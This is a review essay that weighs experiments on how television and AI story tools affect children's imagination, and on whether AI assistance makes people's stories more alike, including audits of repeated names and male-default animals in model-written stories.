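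Imitation could explain the result of the Smurf experiment, but it probably doesn't explain the loss of originality in the box experiment. A child who has just watched a cartoon can put its characters into a story, but an episode about a postman offers little to copy when poking an odd object through a hole. The loss may instead have been a brief after-effect of sitting and watching. But the comparison group had just done jigsaws, and turning pieces round and trying them in different places is good preparation for a box full of holes. Perhaps the jigsaws raised originality and television had no effect. A third group that sat and listened to a story would have helped to separate these explanations.

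Some news reports made the result sound much worse than it was. *Watching just 15 minutes of TV could hurt kids' creativity* (domain-b, 2016) opened with a warning about children who watch 15 minutes or more a day, but Rose had tested a single viewing of about that length and found a temporary effect. The university's account, *Dr Sarah Rose featured on BBC Radio Stoke* (2016), refers to "some time limited effects".

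### Experiments on play

Some researchers have shown children a programme and then watched them play, because finishing a story for an adult or exploring a box in a laboratory isn't the same as playing. Lavigne (2012), in *The Priming Effects of Video Viewing on Preschoolers' Play Behavior*, a thesis that Anderson supervised, used a typical design. Children of about three and a half were randomly assigned to watch roughly 25 minutes of educational television that was mainly about either building things or social pretending, and then had a 30-minute play session. This design can show whether the kind of programme matters, but without a group that watches nothing, it can't show whether the children would have played better with no television.

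The kind of programme seems to matter. Van der Voort and Valkenburg concluded in their 1994 review that very violent programmes reduce imaginative play and that harmless, non-violent ones don't affect it. Educational programmes can increase it, but only in exceptional cases. In some experiments with educational programmes, an adult joined in, so the programme may not have caused all of the increase.

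The finding about violent programmes fits the arousal hypothesis, but it depends on how observers recognise pretending. Two boys who chase each other round a table after a fight scene may be playing a hero and a villain, or they may just be running. If they are pretending but don't say so, an observer may record no imaginative play.

These results also suggest a different cause than the comparisons of video and audio do. A gentle cartoon apparently doesn't reduce play, but it should if pictures themselves suppress imagination. Anderson told Walsh that parents should worry less about the nature of television and more about what their children were learning from it. The two sets of results are still compatible, because a child who has seen pictures of a story may invent less about that story but play as usual afterward.

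Television can also interrupt play when children aren't really watching it. *Background TV disrupts children's play* (Jarrett, 2008) describes an experiment in which Marie Schmidt and colleagues filmed 50 children aged one to three as they played for an hour with a parent nearby. When the television was on, the children played less, and their bursts of focused attention were shorter. The programme was meant for adults, so the toddlers can hardly have been following its script in their play. A toy that talks whenever it detects a pause might interrupt play in a similar way.

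Van der Voort and Valkenburg also found evidence of displacement, in which watching television takes time away from play. An experiment that gives children a room, toys and half an hour to play can't detect this, because the children can't keep watching instead. A programme that does no harm to play in the laboratory could therefore still reduce it at home.

### How far the experiments settle the matter

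Most of the effects in these experiments were brief and tied to the story the children had just seen. Greenfield and colleagues thought these effects might still matter, because children who watch television every day could experience one after another. This is reasonable for a child who always plays straight after watching. It applies less to a child who watches in the evening and plays the next afternoon, unless the brief effects add up to a lasting one. None of these experiments ran long enough to test whether they do.

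In their other 1994 review, on daydreaming and creative imagination, Valkenburg and van der Voort concluded that the evidence leaned towards reduction but didn't prove that television was the cause. The experiments prove cause only for what children invent within minutes of a programme, or at most a week later. The evidence about children's imagination over years comes from surveys and from the three Canadian towns, where television wasn't assigned at random.

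To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers would have to change how much television children in randomly chosen families watched at home for several months, then test the children's imagination on a day when they hadn't watched any. In 1988, Anderson and Collins called for experiments that controlled children's viewing, although they wanted to study homework.

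## Experiments in which children make stories with AI

AI researchers can choose at random which children use a story app, just as television researchers could choose which children saw a cartoon. The app also gives researchers more to measure, because the child helps to make the story. Most experiments so far have tested how good that story is or how much the child says while making it, and few have tested what the child can invent afterwards without the AI.

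### Eight words for every paragraph

The most detailed experiment, reported in *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), used StoryPrompt, a system for making illustrated stories. Forty children aged 7 to 12 at a Chinese public school each made one story with StoryPrompt and one on paper.

StoryPrompt leaves all the writing to the child. The child first picks a main character from a list of ten, gives it three personality traits, and chooses three scenes and an emotion for each. Then the child composes six paragraphs, usually by speaking. Before each one, the language model GPT-3.5 suggests eight keywords based on the story so far, and the child picks one to build the paragraph around. Four of the keywords fit the story closely, and the other four are less obvious but still plausible. If a princess is reading in a garden, the close ones might include "crown" and "storybook",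 and the less obvious ones "moonlight" and "treasure". A child who likes none of them can ask for a new set.

Language models tend to supply the expected next event. The distant words counter this only mildly, since moonlight in a garden is not very surprising. Children who chose more distant words did not get higher or lower marks for creativity or anything else.

After each paragraph, an image generator draws the scene in a comic style, and the child can have it redrawn any number of times. When one nine-year-old's villain looked adorable in the drawing, the boy changed the character's role in the story. Another boy asked for 30 new drawings, 22 of them for the last paragraph, because he wanted the picture to be exactly right.

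For the paper story, children got sheets with six boxes, markers and some reference pictures. They sketched the story, made notes and told it aloud. Each child made the two stories in random order. Five experts rated all the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity, richness, coherence and structure. They didn't know which stories came from StoryPrompt, but they knew each child's school year and allowed for it. Two children ran out of time on the paper story, so the analysis covers the other 38.

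Children's stories scored about a quarter of a point higher on average with StoryPrompt than on paper, but 11 of the 38 children scored lower with it. Fan and colleagues ranked the children by their paper stories and divided them into thirds to see who had gained.

| Average change from paper to StoryPrompt | Weakest third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|
| All four marks together | +0.81 | −0.29 |
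| Creativity and richness | +1.33 | −0.09 |
| Coherence and structure | +0.29 | −0.49 |

### Did it hold back the best storytellers?

The table fits the prediction, drawn from Salomon's and Vygotsky's ideas, that help benefits children who can't yet do something and hinders those who can. The extreme cases fit it too. The boy with the lowest paper mark, 1.35, never asked for a new set of keywords. Five of the six he used were distant, and he made each into a turning point, "making up the story step by step as I go". His mark rose to 3.00. The girl with the highest paper mark, 4.65, asked in frustration, "Can I type my own keywords?!", and her mark fell to 3.30.

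But these two children's marks were also the most likely to change anyway, through regression to the mean. The boy with the lowest of the 38 marks probably had a bad day as well as little skill, and the same is probably true of many children in the weakest third. Their marks would have risen the next time even without AI.

Fan and colleagues found the pattern both among children who had used StoryPrompt first and among those who had started on paper, so practice doesn't explain it. The pattern also held when they ranked the paper stories using some of the experts' marks and calculated the gains using the others'. This accounts for the chance of getting a generous marker, but not for day-to-day changes in how well a child tells stories. A child who was tired when telling the paper story could have received lower marks from all five experts.

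In another check, each extra point a child scored on the paper story went with an average of only 0.24 extra points on the StoryPrompt story. The researchers compared this with a full point and concluded that StoryPrompt had compressed the marks. But a child's marks would also vary between two paper stories, so a full point is the wrong comparison. If an extra point on one paper story went with, say, 0.6 of a point on the next, the gap between the better and worse halves of the class would shrink by 40% without any AI. With StoryPrompt it shrank by 83.5%, from 1.03 points to 0.17. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell how much of that is luck without a second paper story or a separate test beforehand.

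Two other results are harder to attribute to luck. Children who had rated their own writing ability lower tended to gain more, which a bad day with the paper story is unlikely to explain. The marks were also less spread out with StoryPrompt, with less than half the variance. Luck wouldn't shrink the spread, because about as many children should have a bad day the second time, even if they were different children. Going by the reported figures, chance would produce a difference in spread that large only about one time in fifty.

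So the marks probably did converge, but possibly only because weak storytellers caught up. For example, StoryPrompt could have raised every child's creativity and richness by 0.6 and left coherence and structure unchanged, while luck raised every mark by 0.4 for the weakest third and lowered every mark by 0.4 for the strongest third. The weakest third would then have gained 1.0 in creativity and richness and 0.4 in coherence and structure. The strongest third would have gained 0.2 in creativity and richness and lost 0.4 in coherence and structure. The real figures are fairly close to these, although the strongest third did a little worse and the weakest third gained more in creativity and richness. The girl's complaint is good evidence that the keywords hindered her, but there is only weak evidence that they held back strong storytellers in general.

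It isn't clear that the weak storytellers gained because of the AI's ideas, either. One fifth-grader drew elaborate pictures for her paper story and then told it in only 81 Chinese characters. With StoryPrompt, which did the drawing for her, she told a story of 476. Longer paper stories got much higher marks, so sparing children the drawing could have raised their marks by itself. Fan and colleagues think that both causes played a part, since some children lacked ideas and others lacked attention to spare. To separate these causes, another group could tell stories without drawing, using keywords from a shuffled pack of cards. If they did as well as the StoryPrompt group, the language model would have helped no more than the cards did.

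The comparison by thirds was also a reanalysis of data the group had published in 2025. It involved many comparisons among 38 children, and Fan and colleagues treat the results as patterns to test with more children.

### Similar marks and similar stories

The marks became more alike, but this isn't evidence that AI makes children's stories alike, because marks don't measure what a story is about. A story about a witch who is afraid of volcanoes and one about a robot who fails a spelling test can both score 3.5. Fan and colleagues make this distinction and don't claim to have measured how similar the texts were.

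StoryPrompt could have made the children's stories more alike or more different. It bases its keywords on each child's story, so children who begin differently will mostly see different words. But two children who both begin with a princess in a castle may both get the word "crown". A researcher could find out by comparing all 703 pairs of StoryPrompt stories, then doing the same with the paper stories. The same children made both sets, so differences between children wouldn't distort the comparison.

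Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for children's stories, with this system or any other. *The role of generative AI in facilitating children's creative thinking*, a review of the research, counts 11 studies of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied and unusual ideas. It also counts nine of narrative creativity, which includes plot, vocabulary and the invention of characters. Originality scores often depend on how rare an idea is, so they could reveal some sameness, but only if researchers compare the children who used AI with each other. If they use a standard list of common answers instead, forty children who all borrow the same unusual idea from a chatbot will all look original.

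### Hearing an AI's ideas

An AI might also help children by giving them examples. Armitage, Crimston and Redshaw, psychologists at the University of Queensland, tested this in *Preliminary insights into the effects of ChatGPT on children's creativity* (2024). They gave 140 children aged 6 to 11 the Alternative Uses Test before and after one of three activities. Some children heard AI-generated uses for three objects as single words, others heard AI-generated uses described in whole sentences, and the rest drew a picture containing the three objects. The second test used different objects, and the scorers didn't know which activity each child had done. Creativity scores rose by an average of 0.55 for the children who heard AI ideas and 0.04 for those who drew.

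The children thought of their later answers without help from AI, and they couldn't simply repeat what they had heard, because the objects had changed.

The experiment shows that hearing ideas helped more than drawing did, but it lacked a group that heard ideas from people. If hearing other children's ideas had also raised scores by 0.55, ChatGPT would have been a convenient source of examples but no better than a classmate. If it had raised scores by more, ChatGPT's ideas would have been a poor substitute for a classmate's. There would be something special about the AI's ideas, perhaps that they were stranger or more varied, only if hearing other children's ideas had raised scores by less.

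Another useful group would have heard only ordinary uses, such as a bucket for carrying water. A six-year-old may not realise that a silly answer is allowed, and hearing that a bucket can be a hat makes that clear. Children in television experiments also seemed more willing to invent in a second session, once they knew the task. If hearing ordinary uses had helped nearly as much as hearing unusual ones, the children would mainly have needed practice in listing things. If it hadn't helped at all, they would probably have learned from the unusual ideas.

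Even if children do come up with more ideas, their ideas could become more alike. After hearing about the bucket, a child might say that a bowl, a basket and a lampshade can also be hats. That child has more ideas than before, but if the whole class heard about the bucket, the other children's ideas may also be about hats.

In *Fostering children's creativity through LLM-driven storytelling with a social robot*, Elgarf, Salam and Peters (2024) tested whether children would pick up creativity from a partner during a story. At a technology museum in Stockholm, children aged 5 to 10 took turns with a robot to add to a story set in a castle. A person operated the robot from a distance, choosing its lines at random from ideas that people in a survey had rated as either original or unoriginal. The lines often had nothing to do with what the child had just said, which frustrated the children. Among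 the 32 children in the analysis, those whose robot gave original ideas had neither more ideas nor more original ones than those whose robot gave unoriginal ideas.

For a second experiment, the researchers trained two versions of GPT-3 on children's story ideas, one on creative ideas and the other on uncreative ones, so that the robot could respond to the child. They tested 103 children aged 7 to 9 at British international schools in Stockholm and analysed the results of 93. About half took turns with the robot, and the rest heard a whole story from it and then told one of their own. This time the children with the creative robot mentioned more story elements, drew them from more categories, such as places and times, and used more words, but their ideas were no more original on average.

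The three gains may be weaker evidence of creativity than they seem. Children could stop whenever they liked, and sessions lasted from 5 to 25 minutes, so a more interesting robot could have raised all three scores just by keeping children there longer. The researchers had also chosen the "creative" training ideas partly because they had more words and more elements. A child who copied the robot by saying more would score higher without inventing anything unusual.

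Two stories show how the researchers judged originality. A child with the uncreative robot used only a fish, a lake, a key and a chest, all of them shown on the screen. A child with the creative robot used a king and a treasure from the screen and added a cave and a map. The researchers considered the second story more original because of these additions, although neither is very surprising in a story about treasure.

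This experiment also lacked a group without AI. The uncreative robot could have bored children into saying less, which would make the other robot seem helpful even if it had no effect. Taking turns with the robot was no better for creativity than listening to it first, and children liked the game more when they listened first and then told their own story. Elgarf and colleagues suggest that the children preferred telling a story without a robot interfering.

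### An AI partner or a human one

Other experiments compared AI with the partner it might replace. In *Young Children's Creative Storytelling with ChatGPT vs. Parent* (Chin, Lee and colleagues, 2024), eight children aged 5 and 6 made up stories with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and with a parent. Exchanges with parents were shorter and more frequent than those with ChatGPT, and parents asked more about characters and settings. ChatGPT gave more praise, and more of the children chose it as their favourite. The concern is that such praise might leave children with no reason to look for a better idea, but an experiment with eight families can't show whether it had that effect.

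In a larger comparison by Liu and colleagues (2025), which Fan and colleagues summarise, 73 children aged 4 to 8 made stories with an AI or a person. The children with the AI gave more short answers and fewer detailed ones than those with a person. About half of their detailed answers were only a string of actions, whereas children with a human partner also filled in the background and explained why things happened. For example, a child asked what a giant did next might tell the AI that he got up, shouted and fell over, but tell a person that he shouted because his tooth hurt and nobody ever visited him.

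*Mathemyths* (2024), which describes an AI storyteller that also teaches children mathematical words, found a similar difference, but only among older children. Their answers to the AI were about 40% shorter than other children's answers to a person, and 10.9% of answers to the AI were uncertain, compared with 0.5% of answers to a person. Younger children's answers were about the same length with either partner. Across all ages, children contributed 0.44 ideas per prompt with the AI and 0.62 with a person, but individual children varied so much that this gap may be due to chance.

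A short answer can still be imaginative, since it takes only a few words to say that an iceberg is a giant's tooth. Whether a child gives reasons matters more than length, because a story in which things happen for a reason is harder to invent than a list of events. A child who leaves the reasons out is either not thinking of them or leaving them to the AI.

One possible cause of the short answers is that the AI misheard the children. In *I Said Knight, Not Night!* (Li, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), 71 children aged 4 to 8 spent about 20 minutes making stories, either with GPT-4 through a smart speaker or with an adult sitting beside them. The conversation broke down 105 times with the AI, most often because of unclear or misheard speech, and 74 times with the adult. Yet the children tried to repair it only 45 times with the AI, but 58 times with the adult.

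In nine of those 45 attempts, the child went along with the mistake. No child did this with an adult. One child said "Perhaps", which the AI took for "a hat". It asked what colour the hat was, and the child smiled awkwardly and said, "Yellow." The child clearly let the AI decide what was in the story. Little was lost here, because "perhaps" wasn't much of an idea, but a child who said "knight" and got a story about the night would have lost more.

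The children may also have said less because nobody was there to nod and look interested. *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?* (2025) tested this by having 119 children aged 4 to 8 make stories with an AI through a speaker, with a person they could see, or with a person they could hear only through a speaker. The children communicated very differently with the visible person than with the AI. The hidden person and the AI seemed much more alike to them, with only subtle differences. Some of what looks like a reaction to AI may therefore be a reaction to talking with a partner they can't see.

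Three of these experiments had children of the same ages make up stories with an AI or a person. They were so similar that they may have shared some participants, and they probably should not count as three separate confirmations. They also set a high standard for the AI, because few children have an adult at home who will spend twenty minutes asking about their story. Chin and colleagues started from the problem that parents struggle to find the time. Even a child who gives an AI brief answers invents more of the story than a child watching a cartoon.

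### When the AI writes the whole text

In most of these experiments, the child supplied a large part of the story, but chatbots can also write a whole text from a short prompt. *Supporting children's creative process in the context of developing their literacy in artificial intelligence* (Kačinová and Regrutová, 2026) compared such texts with children's own. At workshops in a Slovak university, 87 primary school pupils wrote their own texts, mainly poetry, and also prompted ChatGPT and a similar tool, TalkAI, to write others. Outside evaluators judged both sets by the standards of literary criticism and found the children's texts more original and the AI's more accurate in form and language.

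The study compared two kinds of text, so it can't show what AI does to a child's own writing. It does suggest that pupils who hand in the AI's version give up some originality in exchange for fewer mistakes. Even that finding depends on the evaluators' judgment, and they could probably recognize many of the children's texts by the mistakes. This could have affected their ratings, because an odd phrase can seem fresh if the reader thinks a nine-year-old wrote it and clumsy if they think a machine did.

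The pupils also contributed ideas through their prompts. If a girl asks for a poem about a snail who delivers letters to the moon, the best idea in the finished poem is hers, but she gets no credit for it when the two texts are compared. It would be fairer to check whether the AI kept the snail and the moon at the centre of the poem or surrounded them with lines that would suit any animal.

### What children invent afterwards

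Apart from the test of alternative uses, *Colin* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what children can invent alone after working with an AI. It studied a system that uses GPT-4 to tell a story, asks the child how it should continue and lets the child draw parts of it. Afterwards, 20 children aged 5 to 13 had to tell a new story with a similar theme but a different plot, using characters and scenes that the system picked at random.

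Eight children produced a story of their own, and nine retold the original. Three of the youngest, aged 5 and 6, couldn't produce their own story. Fan and colleagues summarise this as a success for the older children, but that overlooks the nine who only retold what they had heard.

Those nine resemble the first-graders who borrowed most of their characters from a Smurf cartoon, and a critic could say that they followed the AI's story instead of inventing their own. But the study had no comparison group, and as many children might have retold a picture book. The researchers also wanted the new story to convey the same message as the old one, which a retelling does. The children were 5 to 13 years old, so the result may mostly reflect their ages.

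The StoryPrompt experiment includes a small test of the same question. Eighteen children used StoryPrompt before making their paper story, and twenty used it afterwards. If the system had taught children something that lasted even a day or two, the first group should have made better paper stories and so gained less from StoryPrompt. They did gain slightly less, 0.21 points compared with 0.32, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Comparing the paper stories directly would be a better test, and could also show whether children reused the AI's keywords when they later worked without it.

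None of these experiments shows what happens after months of making stories with an AI. A single session could easily miss a lasting loss or gain in imagination. A child won't have learned to look for unexpected ideas after getting one good idea from a keyword, or have formed a habit of leaving endings to a chatbot after doing it once.

### Results from older models

The models in these experiments are now several generations old. The robot used GPT-3, from 2020, and StoryPrompt used GPT-3.5, from 2022. Chin, Li, Ye and their colleagues all used GPT-4, from 2023.

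Newer models should change some of these results more than others. They can keep better track of a long story, and newer speech systems should mishear fewer words, so children may have less reason to give short answers or put up with a yellow hat. Newer models could also help weak storytellers with coherence and structure, which StoryPrompt did little to improve. But a better model wouldn't have helped the girl who wanted to type her own keywords, because her problem was with the menu.

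A better model may also tempt children to do less of the writing. StoryPrompt offered eight keywords for each paragraph and the child wrote all the sentences, whereas a current chatbot can finish the whole story well in seconds. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative but different writers' stories more alike.

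## Whether stories made with AI become more alike

A class's stories can become more alike even if each one improves, and this can be measured by counting the pairs of stories that share a plot. Suppose thirty children each write a story alone, with ten plots used twice and ten used once. Ten of the 435 possible pairs share a plot, so two stories picked at random have a 2.3% chance of matching.

Next term the same thirty children write with an AI app, and judges rate every child's story higher than before. But the stories now have only six plots, each used by five children. Five of them, for example, write about a lonely lighthouse. Each group of five makes ten matching pairs, so 60 of the 435 possible pairs match, and the chance of drawing two stories with the same plot rises to 13.8%.

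These percentages depend on what counts as the same plot. Someone who treats every rescue as one plot will find far more matches in both terms. A computer can compare the stories' meanings without anyone having to define a plot, but a score such as 0.4 doesn't show whether two stories share a plot, a setting or just a way of talking.

### Eight sentences with or without GPT-4

Most of this research started with *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), in which 293 adults each wrote an eight-sentence story suitable for teenagers and young adults. Writers were randomly assigned to work alone, or with the option of asking GPT-4 for either one three-sentence idea or up to five. Of those who could ask for ideas, 88% did so at least once. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, before learning which writers had had access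 to AI.

Stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than unaided stories. Usefulness here meant suiting the audience and having the potential to become a publishable book. When writers could get only one idea, the gains were 5.4% for novelty and 3.7% for usefulness.

The writers had first taken a short test in which they named ten words as different from each other as possible. Those who did badly on it gained most from the AI, while those who did well neither gained nor lost. Because the test came before the stories, this result is easier to trust than the converging marks in the StoryPrompt experiment, where some children may just have done worse than usual on paper.

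The researchers measured sameness by scoring, from 0 to 100, how close each story was in meaning to the average of the other stories in its group. Access to one AI idea brought stories 0.87 points closer to the average, and access to five brought them 0.72 points closer. The unaided stories' scores spanned 8.1 points, so access to AI ideas moved a story by roughly a tenth of the distance between the least and most typical of them. This does not mean that stories became 10% more alike. A reader comparing two stories would not notice a shift of that size, though it might matter across a million stories.

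Five ideas give a writer more choice than one, but writers who use the same model choose from much the same selection. This may explain why the difference between one idea and five was small.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves the group worse off. The comparison fits a publisher's list of books better than a classroom. A child who writes about a lighthouse doesn't obviously lose anything if four classmates do too, unless the class reads the stories aloud.

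### Repeating the experiment and pooling the results

*Epitome* (2025), which presents a platform for running such experiments, describes a repeat of the experiment in Chinese. AI again made individual stories more creative, especially for less creative participants, and made the stories more alike by a similar margin. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an article by Doshi, Hauser and colleagues in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the same pattern in other tasks, including caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

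Some results that people cite alongside these address a different question, because they mostly compare people's work with AI's. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each essay by a person added about two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as each essay by GPT-4. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares ideas for products and finds that the AI's ideas were less varied than people's in all five datasets. These results show what would happen in the extreme case where everyone handed in the AI's version.

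Two reviews have pooled experiments on people who worked with AI. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found a large loss of variety, 0.86 standard deviations, but that figure reportedly rests on only six results from four studies. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) drew on much more evidence, with 61 results from 19 studies. A conference version of that review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives a smaller effect of 0.33 standard deviations. If you picked one AI-assisted piece and one unaided piece at random, the assisted one would be the more typical about 59% of the time with an effect of 0.33 and about 73% of the time with an effect of 0.86, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

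The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, according to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026). De Rooij and Biskjaer found no strong evidence of differences between writing, visual art and open-ended tasks such as listing uses for a paperclip. A child who can make up any story may therefore lose less variety than one whose teacher has asked for a story about recycling.

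### Who decides what happens

The loss also depends on which part of the work the AI does. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, each story passed through six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories a different person did each step, for others GPT-4 Turbo did them all, and for the rest a person took one role and the AI did everything else. The experiment involved 333 people and produced 427 versions of stories. The table shows how much the stories from the same prompt varied, with 0 meaning that they were identical in meaning.

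| Who made the story | Variety |
|---|---|
| People only | 0.53 |
| AI, with a person making the revisions | 0.40 |
| AI, with a person making the plan | 0.36 |
| AI, with a person writing the first draft | 0.28 |
| AI, with a person giving feedback | 0.21 |
| AI only | 0.19 |

Independent readers still rated the AI-only stories more creative than those written by people, at 5.10 against 4.35 out of 7. But two AI chains given the same prompt both produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

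When people wrote the plan, the stories regained about half of the lost variety, and the AI's later steps didn't remove it. People who wrote the whole first draft contributed far more words but preserved less variety, because they started from the AI's plan and the AI then rewrote their work twice. Feedback from people made almost no difference. A child who only says yes or no to an app's suggestions is much like the people who gave feedback, and might add as little.

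*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) reports the most important contrary result. In one task, people wrote three to five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". In another, they explained why the stars were vanishing from the sky one by one. The researchers compared eleven ways of dividing the work between people and AI, collecting 50 answers to each of four prompts for each one. When people copied the answers of a single model, Qwen3, variety fell sharply. When the model offered ideas and people did the writing, the stories were only slightly less varied than unaided ones, and the explanations were more varied.

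This is closer to Doshi and Hauser's result than it seems, since their writers also got ideas and wrote the stories themselves, and their stories lost only a little variety. Together the experiments suggest that borrowing an idea slightly reduces the variety of a group's stories, while accepting finished text reduces it a lot. The children who used StoryPrompt got single words and made up every sentence, so their stories were less likely to become alike.

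### When only some people use AI

Nguyen and colleagues also worked out how variety changes as more people adopt the same AI. Two stories picked at random can both come from AI users, both from people working alone, or one from each. If a share *x* of a large population uses the AI, the chance that two stories match is

(1 − *x*)² × *H* + *x*² × *A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *B*

where *H* is the chance of a match between two unaided stories, *A* the chance between two AI-assisted ones, and *B* the chance between one of each. (Their own formula uses differences instead of matches, but the reasoning is the same.)

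Suppose *H* is 2.3% and *A* is 13.8%, as in the class of thirty, and *B* is zero because the AI's plots never match those the children think of alone. The chance of a match is then 4.0% if half the children use the app, but 2.0% if only one in seven does, which is lower than the 2.3% with no AI. The first few users add plots that nobody else has, and matches become more common than they would be without AI only once enough children draw on the same six plots.

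Several curves in the experiment peaked at partial adoption, mostly when the AI drew on a mixture of models. But the researchers simulated adoption by mixing answers from different groups, and didn't watch people decide whether to use AI. In a real school, the children who chose the app might already have similar tastes.

### After the AI has gone

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's work stays more alike after they stop using AI. If it doesn't, a school can restore variety by having students stop using it. For a week, 61 university students did two creative tasks a day, listing uses for an object and proposing features for a product. From the second day to the sixth, 31 of them had ChatGPT and 30 worked alone. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days, and a month after the experiment they all listed uses for a sponge.

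The ChatGPT group did better while it had ChatGPT, and most of the advantage disappeared on the seventh day. But its answers stayed more alike than the other group's. On the first day, average similarity was 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the other group. For the sponge, it was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other.

That gap is statistically significant but not very convincing. Similarity varies a good deal with the task, ranging from 0.30 to 0.48 on the middle days among students who never had ChatGPT in the experiment, and the follow-up used only one object. The measure is also affected by wording, so students who had read ChatGPT's lists for five days may have copied its phrasing while still thinking of their own uses. The paper is also inconsistent about novelty at the follow-up, since the text reports no difference between the groups but one of the tables lists a significant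 one.

De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of a carry-over in the few studies that retested people later, but Dolan reports that they regard this as preliminary. Nobody appears to have tested for a carry-over with stories or with children.

### What models repeat

Researchers can also study AI stories without human participants, by asking a model for the same story many times. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

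To measure this in longer stories, Xu and colleagues divided each story into segments. For each segment, they had a model continue the story many times from various earlier points and calculated the share of continuations that included something like the original segment. The segment's score is an average of the negative logarithms of those shares. An event that appears in half the continuations contributes 0.7, and one that appears in a hundredth of them contributes 4.6. Repetitions from earlier points, where the model has less of the story to go on, count for more. Across 100 stories and about 3,700 segments, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 often repeated combinations of events from their own and each other's stories, but seldom produced the events in stories by people.

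This is good evidence that the models repeat themselves but weaker evidence that people don't, because the researchers compared the human stories with the models' continuations and not with other people's. A hundred people asked to finish Kafka's story might also send the man second left quite often. The human and AI chains make a fairer comparison because each story was compared only with others from its own group, and the human stories were clearly more varied.

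Names are the easiest repetition to spot. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) counts them in batches of 200 stories. In the worst-affected models, the most common names appeared 30 to 75 times per batch. Elara and Elias Thorne are among the names that recur often, and one list includes 44 characters called Hemlock, all from Google's Gemma 3.

Switching to another company's model adds less variety than one might expect. Dolan describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people the same tests of verbal creativity, including the Alternative Uses Test. Most of the chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were much more alike than the people's. The tests involved short answers rather than stories, but stories by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 also shared plots.

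### Bears are nearly always "he"

Few audits have looked at the kind of stories children hear. In *Neutrality Bites*, a University of Washington audit, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to complete a line in up to three sentences: "... and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving, ..." They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the place (river, farm, kitchen or store) and the randomness setting, and collected 23,800 completions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.1 and OLMo3 7B.

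The animal was "she" in 2.2% of the stories and "he" in 40.6%. In the rest, the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. Of 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a female bear. More than half of the female animals were cats.

In an earlier survey by the data-journalism site The Pudding, people completed almost the same line, and 13.4% of their 1,327 animals were female. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely to produce a female animal. But the survey used only the river setting, where 2.8% of the models' animals were female, so the comparable difference is closer to five times.

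By the same figures, two random river stories by models would have heroes of the same sex about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for stories by people, leaving out animals without a gender. But the University of Washington (2026) notes that Melanie Walsh had earlier examined 300 popular children's books and found that most common kinds of animal were usually male there too, though cats, ducks and birds leaned slightly female.

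Google's Gemini Storybook, which makes illustrated stories for children, produced three male animals in three stories when GeekWire tried it. Three stories are too few to prove anything, but the result is consistent with AI making stories more alike. A child can change this default with one word, such as "her" in a request for a story about a bear and her sister, but the default still matters for children who don't think to do this.

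Another audit suggests that telling a model about the child can add assumptions to its stories as well as variety. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words with one main character and a clear moral. They varied who was telling the story, which of 35 countries the family came from, and whether the listener was a daughter or a son. Among the 62,873 stories they kept, those for sons had 8.5% more words about agency, such as taking action and achieving things, and 6.7% fewer about warmth and relationships than those for daughters.

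Nearly every story contained both kinds of word, so the difference is one of emphasis, and a parent would need to read a great many stories to notice it. Muthukumarana and colleagues also did not measure how alike the stories for daughters were. But if the stories for every girl are nudged in the same direction, they are alike in a way that a parent might not expect from personalised stories.

### Why the output repeats

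The obvious explanation is that a language model favours likely continuations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes*, found that when three GPT models produced words by association, the words stayed closer to the starting point than people's did. A story that stays close to its opening will resemble other stories with the same opening.

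This can't be the whole explanation, though. If a model had learned the patterns of human writing perfectly, and the temperature left its probabilities unaltered, its stories would be about as varied as the human stories it learned from. Xu and colleagues used that temperature for Kafka's story, and half the continuations still involved taking the second left. Either the model had learned the patterns imperfectly, or something later narrowed the range of what it wrote.

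The main suspected cause is training that favours replies people like. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a penguin story in which a whale arrives, and 40% prefer one with a dentist. A storyteller who wanted to reflect their tastes would use the dentist in four stories out of ten. A model trained to please the most raters with each story would use the whale nearly every time. The raters don't choose this sameness, because each of them judges only one or two replies and never sees the full set. This would explain much of the similarity, but testing it requires comparing the same model before and after such training, and none of these story studies did that.

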